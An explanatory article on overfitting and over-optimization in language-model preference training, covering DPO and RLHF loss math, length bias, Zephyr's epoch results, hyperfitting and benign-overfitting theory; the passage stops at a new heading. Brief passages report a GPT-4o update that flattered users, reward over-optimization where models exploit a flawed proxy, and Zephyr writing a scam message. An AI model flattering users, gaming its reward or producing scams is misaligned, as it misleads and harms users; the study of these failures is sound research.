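# When Overfit Preference Optimization Still Generalizes, and What That Implies for Alignment

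## Preference training and the meanings of overfitting

In preference training, one stage of building a language model, developers train the model on judgments that one response is better than another. Each judgment, called a comparison or preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, the one a labeller picked (the chosen response) and the other (the rejected response). The labeller may be a paid worker, a user or another language model. Developers use comparisons for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tact, and people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

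In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and therefore does worse on new ones. In preference training, people use the word for several distinct problems, which can occur separately. Language models often rank all their training comparisons correctly. Some of them then write better responses to new prompts even though their loss on held-out comparisons has risen, while others get worse before finishing one pass through the data.

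Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older form of preference training. The stages are ordered roughly from the hardest reward for a model to game to the easiest. Mathematics and code come early because a program can check the answers. Training against a learned judge of open-ended quality comes last, to keep it as short as possible. On a set of creative-writing prompts, that last stage raised the model's win rate (how often a judge prefers its responses to a baseline's) from 38.6% to 53.0%.

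Many developers now use a simpler method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call standard in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a language model for European Portuguese, describes, for example, training on 478,000 comparisons for one epoch (a single pass over the data), which took twelve hours on 64 graphics processors.

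### One comparison, from label to loss

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" The short one reads "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long one makes much the same three points in about forty words, adding mentions of jogging, cortisol and "muscular fortification". Suppose a labeller picks the long one.

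In RLHF this label first goes to a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the chosen response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

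Here $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the sigmoid function and $m$ is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeller picks $y^+$, and a margin of 3 means 95%. The loss for the comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. At a margin of 3 the loss is 0.05, and at a margin of −3, a confident mistake, it is 3.05. The loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even when the model already ranks them correctly. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

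Next, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Call the model in training $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and call the frozen model from which it started, normally the SFT model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

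The first term is the average score of responses that the model itself writes to the training prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift to responses unlike any that the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

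Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best possible solution of the objective above is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

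$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the margin. What is left for the model in training is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting it into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat m), \qquad \hat m = \hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)$$

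Each training step is meant to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a weight of $\sigma(-\hat m)$, where $\hat m$ is the implicit margin. The weight is one half at the start, near one for a comparison that the model ranks badly wrong, and near zero once the margin is large. At the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit margin of 1 requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the reference. DPO computes its loss only on the responses in the data and never samples from the model, whereas RLHF scores what the model writes during training. A low DPO loss is therefore only indirect evidence about the model's own answers.

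### Four faults under one name

*Memorizing the training comparisons.* A model can fit a label by learning a general rule that predicts it or by memorizing it. Training accuracy, the share of training comparisons that the model ranks correctly, cannot by itself distinguish the two unless it exceeds what any general rule could reach. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If labellers judge independently, no rule could correctly predict more than about 84% of new labels at that rate of agreement. A reward model that correctly ranked every training comparison from such labellers would therefore have memorized at least one label in six.

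Jiang and colleagues measured memorization more directly, because a memorized label can reveal a labeller's opinions. They used a model's scores to guess which response the labeller had picked, and measured how much more accurate these guesses were than those from an untrained base model. They then subtracted the improvement on test comparisons from the improvement on training comparisons. After one epoch of ordinary DPO, the difference was 7.4 to 9.8 percentage points across three datasets. Models can also memorize the text of responses. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that a close relative of DPO made a code-completion model more likely to reproduce its training data than RLHF did.

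In the textbook sense, overfitting is *a gap between results on training comparisons and held-out ones*, measured by validation loss and ranking accuracy. The gap can exist without the held-out results getting worse. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, where DPO had a memorization advantage of almost ten points, Jiang and colleagues still saw the test loss fall from 0.693 to between 0.60 and 0.63, with ranking accuracy of 62% to 66%.

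Held-out results can also deteriorate quickly. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives up to 36 comparisons per prompt. When they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, each response appeared repeatedly, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Processing all the comparisons from each prompt together prevented this overfitting.

Validation loss and accuracy need not move together, and much of the later argument depends on this. Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out comparisons correctly, with a margin of 0.5 whether it is right or wrong, which gives a validation loss of 0.62. If further training stretches every margin to 3 without changing any ranking, accuracy stays at 70%, but the loss rises to 0.95, worse than guessing, because the model is now confident in its mistakes. So a rising validation loss may mean that the model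 ranks responses less accurately, or only that it has become too confident in the same rankings.

*Over-optimization* occurs when a model raises its score on a proxy for quality, such as a reward model's score or the implicit reward in DPO, while its responses get worse. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, where accuracy drops on held-out data for the same task. In over-optimization, the model gets better at the proxy even on held-out data, but "the metric itself was never quite right". In *Lecture 9* of his course, he calls this a problem of measurement, not generalization. More held-out comparisons of the same kind would therefore not expose it. A judge that had no part in the reward can expose it, for example people who compare the model's responses with a baseline's at several points in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model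 Overoptimization* (2023) tracked quality in this way, with a larger reward model in place of people.

Overfitting and over-optimization are harder to separate in practice. Lambert lists overfitting of the reward model among the sources of over-optimization, so the errors that the language model exploits may arise because the reward model memorized its comparisons.

A model can learn to predict the labels by a rule other than the standard the developers meant to convey. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with simulated robots, for which the researchers knew the true reward and could give the learner over 52,000 comparisons. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. The spoon came from in front of the face in most of the recorded attempts, so the signed distance between spoon and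 mouth predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of test comparisons correctly, but it gave its highest scores for moving the spoon past the mouth, even behind the patient's head. In another task, an arm had to reach a target. Test accuracy was 96.6%, slightly above training accuracy, but a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward.

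Both robots were also over-optimized, since training pushed them into situations where the learned reward and the true one disagreed. But the rule was wrong before any optimization, and it could have stayed harmless as long as every spoon came from the front. Finding such a fault requires situations unlike the training data, chosen so that the intended standard and its alternatives give different answers. With language models, it also requires being somewhat clear about what the standard is. Ouyang and colleagues specify that their procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to broader human values.

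### A labeller who picks the longer answer

Suppose the labeller in the exercise example picks the longer answer in 70 of 100 comparisons. The developers wanted informative answers, and in this data the longer answer was usually the more informative one. A reward model that learns only "longer is better" will rank 70% of its training comparisons correctly. That rule is too simple to store individual labels, so the model has memorized none of them. It also gets about 70% on held-out comparisons from the same labeller, so there is no generalization gap.

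The 70% figure is exaggerated for the sake of the example. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always picking the longer response matched 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the labels in three datasets. On the first dataset, a properly trained reward model matched only 61.5%, so length alone gave about half of the model's improvement over chance.

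Win rate is supposed to catch what held-out comparisons miss, but it won't if the judge and the labeller have the same preferences. Singhal and colleagues came close to testing this when they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. Against the SFT model, the length-trained model won 56% of the time on one dataset and 64% on another, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models, which may have favoured longer responses, but that cannot fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses also gave longer text on both datasets and won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler and so forced the length-trained model to become more descriptive. Either way, the win rate could not distinguish a reward for length from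 a reward learned from people's judgments.

The length rule fails when a longer response is not more informative. If a user asks for a one-line answer, the rule still gives a page-long response a higher score. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for this kind of failure by rewriting responses so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. When the feature was length, the models they tested scored the padded version higher 60.1% of the time. Across five such features, including jargon and flattery, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

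Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score computed on a fixed distribution of test responses, including ranking accuracy and win rate, can certify that a bias such as length bias has been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and two that rank every pair identically can still produce different language models, because training depends on the size of the reward differences as well as their sign. When the researchers added a length penalty to RLHF, responses got shorter as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They recommend examining responses from the trained model itself and tracking several features at once.

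OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, with flattery instead of length. An update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, validated nearly anything a user said. According to Lambert, offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

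The length rule shows that doing well on training and held-out comparisons guarantees neither good responses nor the right rule. It is less clear when a model that memorizes its comparisons, or does worse on held-out ones, will still keep improving its responses and following the intended rule. Zephyr, a 2023 chat model, shows that this can happen at least for the responses, since its developers trained it beyond perfect accuracy on its comparisons without hurting its chat scores.

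## Cases where training past the validation optimum helped

OpenAI found something similar in supervised fine-tuning a year before Zephyr. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. The model began to overfit on validation loss after the first epoch, but they kept training because more epochs raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings of its responses. They chose the final SFT model by reward-model score.

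The human ratings are better evidence than the reward-model scores, because a checkpoint picked for its score will have a high one whether or not its responses are better. The two measures are also not fully independent, since the reward model was trained on data from the team of labellers that did most of the rating. The learning rate fell during training, so a model from the end of the run differs from an early checkpoint in more than the number of passes over the data.

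Loss and ratings can diverge because they evaluate different text. In SFT, validation loss depends on how much probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of a response somebody else wrote, while raters judge what the model writes itself. Suppose a sentence has two equally good continuations and the labeller used the second. A model that gives each of them 50% has a loss of 0.69 at that point. A model that gives the first 99% and the second 1% has a loss of 4.6, yet it writes an equally good sentence.

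### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained several pre-trained language models on just 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, for 20 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero. Validation loss never fell during this training.

To test the models' writing, the researchers took 300 texts from Wikipedia, BBC News and a fiction dataset, and had each model continue them from the first 32 tokens using greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. Freelance annotators then compared each continuation with the original text. They judged Llama 3.1 8B's long continuations to be at least as good as the original 25.6% of the time before hyperfitting and 42.9% afterwards. TinyLlama, a much smaller model, improved from 4.9% to 34.3%, about level with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without hyperfitting. Over the same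 training, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on the opening passages (the exponential of its average loss per token) rose from 36 to 389.

The models were not just reciting their training passages. When the researchers stopped them from continuing any five-token sequence that appeared in those passages, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B fell only to 41.2%. The subject of the passages had little predictable effect. A model hyperfitted on news did better at continuing fiction (59.3%) than one hyperfitted on fiction (41.0%). Training on the same passages in a different order changed about 30% of the model's top predictions.

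Much of the gain, however, depends on greedy decoding, which tends to make base models repeat the same sentence. The usual remedy is to sample at random from the likelier tokens. With sampling, the original Llama 3.1 8B already reached 38.5%, so most of the improvement disappears. On shorter continuations, there was no improvement, since the original model reached 50.5% with sampling and the hyperfitted one reached 50.1%.

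Chat models repeat themselves less, so they have less to gain from hyperfitting. In long continuations, hyperfitting raised the share of distinct tokens from 32% to 61% for the base version of DeepSeek 7B, but only from 56% to 63% for the chat version. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 65.4% to 58.9% when given no worked examples, though DeepSeek lost only a point or two.

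Hyperfitted models put nearly all their probability on one token, even when it is wrong, and Carlsson and colleagues attribute their high perplexity to this. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) used TinyLlama to test whether hyperfitting only makes a model more confident. They lowered the original model's temperature, which sharpens the probabilities without changing their order, until it was as confident on average as the hyperfitted model. The share of distinct tokens in its text stayed at 0.40, compared with 0.68 for the hyperfitted model.

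That result was predictable, since greedy decoding always picks the most likely token and temperature can't change which token that is. The hyperfitted model's first choice differed from the original's in 43% of steps, which is more informative. In a sample of 256 steps, about 13% of its choices came from below the original model's top ten. These promotions depended on context. When Li and colleagues gave the original model a fixed bonus for the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most, its text became more repetitive. Most of the change inside the network was in the last layer.

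Hyperfitting makes the model overconfident, which raises the validation loss, and it also reorders the model's choices, which improves the text. The validation loss reflects both changes in a single number.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, hyperfitting hardly reduced the share of repeated word pairs (0.66 before, 0.65 after). In a third model, the variety of the text usually peaked between epochs 80 and 140 of a 260-epoch run, so hyperfitting can go on too long. Li and colleagues caution that their measures of variety and repetition do not capture coherence or factual accuracy.

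### Zephyr's three epochs

InstructGPT's SFT stage and hyperfitting both train a model to imitate text, while *Zephyr* trains one on comparisons between responses. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model, on about 200,000 synthetic dialogues, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, all rated by GPT-4. The chosen response had the highest average rating, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the peak learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

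After one epoch of DPO, the model's accuracy on its training comparisons reached 100%. The developers tried one to three epochs of SFT followed by one to three of DPO, and compared the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. One epoch of SFT and three of DPO did best. They also used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model.

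| Training after the base model | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of SFT | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| The same, then one epoch of SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| One epoch of SFT, then one of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| One epoch of SFT, then three of DPO (the final Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.60% |

Imitating the chosen responses made the model worse, so the gain from DPO can't come simply from training on more good answers. The contribution of the second and third epochs is less certain.

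On AlpacaEval, the standard errors are 1.2 points for the one-epoch model and 1.0 for the final one. If the two results are independent, the 4.5-point gap is almost three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Oddly, the first epoch of DPO, when the model saw each comparison for the first time, added less than half a point.

The MT-Bench scores are weaker evidence. Most scores in the grid of SFT and DPO epochs lie between 6.98 and 7.26, and they have no error bars. If GPT-4's ratings of single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 0.22. Most differences in the grid would then be hard to distinguish from noise, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate that model's quality. Lambert, a Zephyr co-author, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that it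 was "not clear" whether longer training really changed the model.

It is also uncertain whether Zephyr had passed its validation optimum. Tunstall and colleagues cite its perfect training accuracy as a sign of overfitting. This suggests memorization, though less strongly than it would with human labellers, because GPT-4 may label more consistently. It doesn't show that held-out accuracy fell or that held-out loss rose. Zephyr is therefore a good example of a model that fitted its training comparisons completely without losing chat quality, but a weaker example of one that improved while its validation results got worse.

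GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback and also scored both benchmarks, so the same preferences shaped both the training data and the evaluation. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favours models trained on its outputs, as well as long answers that may be wrong. One of their own hand-picked samples has this problem. The prompt concerns a startup that invests \$8,000 in its first year and half the previous year's amount in each following year. Zephyr shows its working and correctly gives \$12,000 for two years, but then gives \$12,000 again for three years, when the answer is \$14,000.

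The benchmarks mostly measured helpfulness, and the developers did not evaluate safety. When they asked the model for a scam text message, it wrote one with a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. The higher chat scores after three epochs therefore don't show that longer training did no other harm.

Zephyr's very low learning rate may help explain why three epochs did no visible damage, since they change the model much less than three epochs at an ordinary rate would. Lambert thought the low rate was a large part of what made DPO work, and gave $3 \times 10^{-4}$, 600 times higher, as the usual default.

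But Zephyr's developers also found that longer DPO training made the model worse if SFT had run for more than one epoch. InstructGPT's SFT model was better after 16 epochs than after one, but Ouyang and colleagues were rating the SFT model itself, whereas Zephyr got worse in the DPO stage that followed. InstructGPT's 16 passes over 13,000 prompts also come to only 208,000 training examples, about as many as Zephyr's model saw in a single pass over its 200,000 dialogues. The number of epochs that works for one dataset is therefore a poor guide for another.

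### Epoch counts in later work

Later studies partly repeat Zephyr's result. A second pass over the comparisons sometimes helps a good deal, while a third or fourth adds little.

The closest repetition of Zephyr's result is Tülu 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) lists the same DPO settings as Zephyr, including three epochs. According to Interconnects, the 70-billion-parameter version gained 5 points on AlpacaEval in the first epoch, another 4 in the second and very little in the third. This shows the recipe works on a model ten times larger, but it was a single run with the same comparisons and judge as Zephyr, so it shares most of Zephyr's weaknesses. DPO also badly hurt both models on a test of question answering in many languages.

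*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) measured a narrower skill, whether a chatbot can avoid a topic it has been told not to mention. The model succeeded 65.6% of the time before DPO, and 80.2%, 81.2% and 82.8% of the time after one, two and three epochs. Its developers suspected that the later gains were small because their $\beta$ of 0.5, five times Zephyr's, kept the model closer to the reference model.

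*RainbowPO* (2024) combines several modifications of DPO. Its model's win rate on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length rose from 46.4% after one epoch to 50.9% after two, and was 50.6% after four. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so the gain from the second epoch is well outside the noise, but the slight drop by the fourth could be noise. The researchers found three epochs best, but they had tuned their other settings for three epochs, which puts shorter and longer runs at a disadvantage.

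These results are reported only by epoch, so they can't show whether validation loss was already rising while the model was still improving. They do support the warning in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) that developers can't rely on validation loss to decide when to stop DPO, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of the model's output. The paper also notes that DPO can leave a model worse than it was before training.

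How many epochs a model can train for without getting worse also depends on the loss function. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) used three epochs and a $\beta$ of 0.1 for most of the methods it compared. Those settings made performance collapse with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, so the researchers trained it for one epoch with a much larger $\beta$.

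A further epoch may also push a behaviour too far. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to be less ready to approve of whatever users say they have done. Among responses that clearly took a side, the share endorsing the user's actions fell from 83% after one epoch to 70% after two, and it fell again in the third. The training was meant to lower this share, but the researchers suspect that the continuing decline is over-optimization. Each epoch repeats every stage of the method, so this is not a pure test of reusing the same comparisons. It still shows that whether more epochs help depends on where the behaviour started and where it ought to stop.

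Recent open recipes have mostly moved from three epochs to one. *Tulu 3* (2024) settled on one epoch of length-normalized DPO after testing several learning rates. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers a later model family from the same institute, also specifies one epoch, as does the recipe for AMALIA, the Portuguese model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used two epochs with Zephyr's $\beta$ and learning rate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists DPO sweeps over the learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size, but not the number of epochs.

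The move to one epoch isn't evidence that a second one would hurt. *Olmo 3* cites earlier practice as the reason for its choice. Its developers also had less reason to reuse data, because they had about 200,000 comparisons for the reasoning model, and one pass over those is slightly more training than Zephyr's three passes over 64,000.

The Olmo developers found that stopping early was important for good results even within one pass, so they tuned the number of comparisons. They chose among candidates by benchmark scores and by trying the models themselves. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6% to 62.7%, but lowered the score on an older, easier set of problems from 94.4% to 92.4%.

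In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning, where the model imitates long worked solutions, the Olmo developers were more cautious than OpenAI had been with InstructGPT. They limited training to two epochs on about 2.3 million examples "to avoid overfitting". Many math and coding prompts appear up to 16 times in the data, but with different solutions, so the model can't lower its loss just by memorizing one answer to each prompt. When the developers later tried more SFT on solutions from a stronger model, performance got worse. It improved when they used those same solutions as the chosen responses in DPO, paired with much weaker ones.

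## Benign overfitting and the kind of label noise it tolerates

Zephyr learned to rank every training comparison the way GPT-4 had, including any that GPT-4 had labelled wrongly, yet its chat scores went up. Researchers had similarly found years earlier that standard neural networks could fit every label in a set of training images, even after many of the labels had been made wrong, and still classify new images fairly well.

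A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Overfitting is benign when a model interpolates noisy labels and still predicts new data almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studies when this happens. In preference training, it depends on where the model can store the wrong labels and whether those labels have anything in common.

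### A thousand comparisons, 200 of them wrong

Suppose a model scores a comparison by adding up weighted features, each measuring a difference between the two responses. One feature, quality, occurs in every comparison and always favours the better response by 1. Each comparison also has a private feature of size 1 that occurs nowhere else, such as an odd turn of phrase. Labellers judge 1,000 comparisons and pick the worse response in a random 200 of them.

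Let $y_i$ be 1 if the label on comparison $i$ favours the better response and −1 if it favours the worse one. Let $w_q$ be the weight on quality and $w_i$ the weight on the private feature of comparison $i$. The model fits the label exactly if

$$w_q + w_i = y_i$$

That makes 1,000 equations with 1,001 unknowns, so there are infinitely many exact fits. The natural one to study is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent on squared error converges to it when all weights start at zero, a standard result that *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) takes as its starting point. Since $w_i = y_i - w_q$, the minimum-norm fit minimizes

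$$w_q^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{1000} (y_i - w_q)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1001\,w_q = \sum_i y_i = 800 - 200$, so $w_q = 600/1001$, or about 0.60. The private weight is then about 0.40 for each correct label and −1.60 for each wrong one.

Each new comparison has a private feature the model has never seen, so that feature has zero weight. The score is therefore 0.60 in favour of the better response, and the model ranks every new pair correctly. If the same labellers also get 20% of the held-out labels wrong, the model matches only 80% of those labels, but no other rule could do better. The 20-point gap between training and held-out accuracy looks like ordinary overfitting, although the model has learned the right rule.

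The wrong labels haven't really distorted the quality weight either. With 80% of labels at 1 and 20% at −1, the average label is 0.6, which is the best prediction under squared error.

In real data, no feature is completely private. Suppose each private feature is instead a random mixture of $p$ weak features that all comparisons share, scaled so that its total size stays close to 1. What the model stores for one comparison then affects the scores of others, adding random noise to each new score with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{640/(p-1001)}$. The model ranks about 23% of new pairs wrongly with 2,000 weak features, about 1% with 10,000, and almost none with 100,000. As $p$ falls towards the number of comparisons, 1,000, the error rate approaches 50%, which is the peak in double descent.

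### How thinly the noise must spread

Bartlett and colleagues found the general condition for benign overfitting in minimum-norm linear regression. They assume that each label is a linear function of the features plus noise that averages zero whatever the features are. The condition depends on the variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the features along a set of uncorrelated directions. In the example, quality is a high-variance direction and the $p$ weak features are low-variance ones.

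Two quantities, both called effective ranks, measure how evenly the variance is spread once the $k$ strongest directions have been set aside:

$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}$$

If $m$ directions remain and all have the same variance, both effective ranks equal $m$. If one of the remaining directions has nearly all the variance, both are close to 1. In general, $R_k$ is at least $r_k$ and at most $r_k^2$.

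Let $n$ be the number of training examples, and let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. The $k^*$ strongest directions are the ones in which the model has to estimate weights in the ordinary way. The others can absorb noise. Up to constant factors, the extra error that noisy labels cause on new data is the variance of the noise multiplied by

$$\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}$$

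The term $k^*/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ examples. The term $n/R_{k^*}$ is the error from fitting the noise in $n$ labels with the weak directions. This second term is small only if there are far more weak directions than examples and none of them is much stronger than the rest. Each weak direction then fits a little of the noise and hardly affects any new prediction.

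Bartlett and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If $k^*$ is a large enough fraction of $n$, interpolation always adds an error proportional to the noise. Separately, the total variance divided by that of the strongest direction must be small compared with $n$ to ensure that the model can still learn the signal.

In the example with weak features, quality has variance 1 and each weak feature has variance $1/p$. Then $r_0 = 2$ and $r_1 = R_1 = p$, so $k^* = 1$ once $p$ is large enough. With 1,000 comparisons and 100,000 weak features, the two terms are 0.001 and 0.01.

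Benign overfitting requires many weak directions with a small total variance, and these conditions are hard to meet together. In an infinite-dimensional space with fixed variances, it is rare. Variances that shrink like $1/k^{1.1}$ fall too fast, while variances that shrink like $1/k$ have an infinite sum. Only rates in a narrow range between these work, such as $1/(k \log^2 k)$. In a finite space whose dimension grows faster than the number of examples, many more patterns of variance work. Adding the same small variance to every direction can be enough, even if the original variances shrink very quickly.

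The condition also depends on the setting. The proof requires features to be independent along different directions. Bartlett and colleagues note that this is untrue of neural networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows that when the fit minimizes a different measure of the weights' size, such as the sum of their absolute values, the outcome can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

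### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Between harmless and ruinous overfitting there is a middle class, to which Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, assign most neural networks that interpolate. They classify a training method by what happens to its error on new data as the training set grows without limit. Translated to comparisons, where guessing gives 50% errors, the classes are:

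| Class | Error on new comparisons in the limit | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest that any rule can reach | A vote among the most similar training examples, with slowly more voters as the data grow |
| Tempered | Higher than that, but below 50% | Copying the label of the single most similar training example |
| Catastrophic | 50% | Regression with exactly as many parameters as examples |

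The copying method gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the copied label is wrong about 20% of the time, even when a larger training set supplies a closer example. In a vote among many neighbours, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, but a model that votes no longer interpolates.

Mallinar and colleagues worked out all three classes for kernel regression, which is linear regression on a very large set of features computed from the input. Suppose the variances shrink like $1/i^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ above 1. The squared error on new noisy labels then approaches $\alpha$ times the variance of the noise, while the best possible error is the variance of the noise itself. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the model's error stays about 50% above the best possible, however much training data it gets. Their results suggest that overfitting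 is benign when the variances shrink more slowly than any such power, and catastrophic when they shrink faster than any power. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations match its predictions.

They then trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels at random. Networks that fitted every label had an error rate on clean test images roughly equal to the flip rate, and more data did not eliminate these errors. If a reward model behaved the same way with 20% of its labels flipped, it would rank about 20% of new pairs wrongly and match only 68% of equally noisy held-out labels.

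Networks trained with early stopping did much better. On images of house-number digits, their test error fell towards zero as the data grew, even with many flipped labels. In a simpler task, a network came close to the best possible error early in training, then got worse as it fitted the noise. This is similar to what the usual advice about overfitting predicts, although the increase in error levelled off.

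The theorems on benign overfitting and these experiments differ mainly in dimension. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the results on benign overfitting in neural networks need data with far more dimensions than examples. Mallinar and colleagues kept the task fixed and added examples. The number of parameters alone doesn't show that preference training fits the theorems' high-dimensional setting, even though a language model has billions of parameters and sees perhaps a few hundred thousand comparisons. If most of the variance lies in a few thousand directions, the effective ranks are small no matter how many parameters there are.

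A network may also learn a good rule that its answers don't reflect. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 (taking the remainder after division by 113), with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. At 80%, the networks answered new sums poorly. Each neuron's weights followed a wave-like pattern, and keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron made test accuracy nearly perfect. The removed parts had mostly been storing the wrong labels.

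A model could still learn addition when 80% of the labels were wrong because the errors were spread over 112 wrong answers. For any sum, the right answer had a 20% chance of being the label, while each wrong answer had only a 0.7% chance. A preference comparison has only one wrong answer, so if 80% of the labels were wrong, a model would learn to prefer the worse response.

### Errors that follow a pattern

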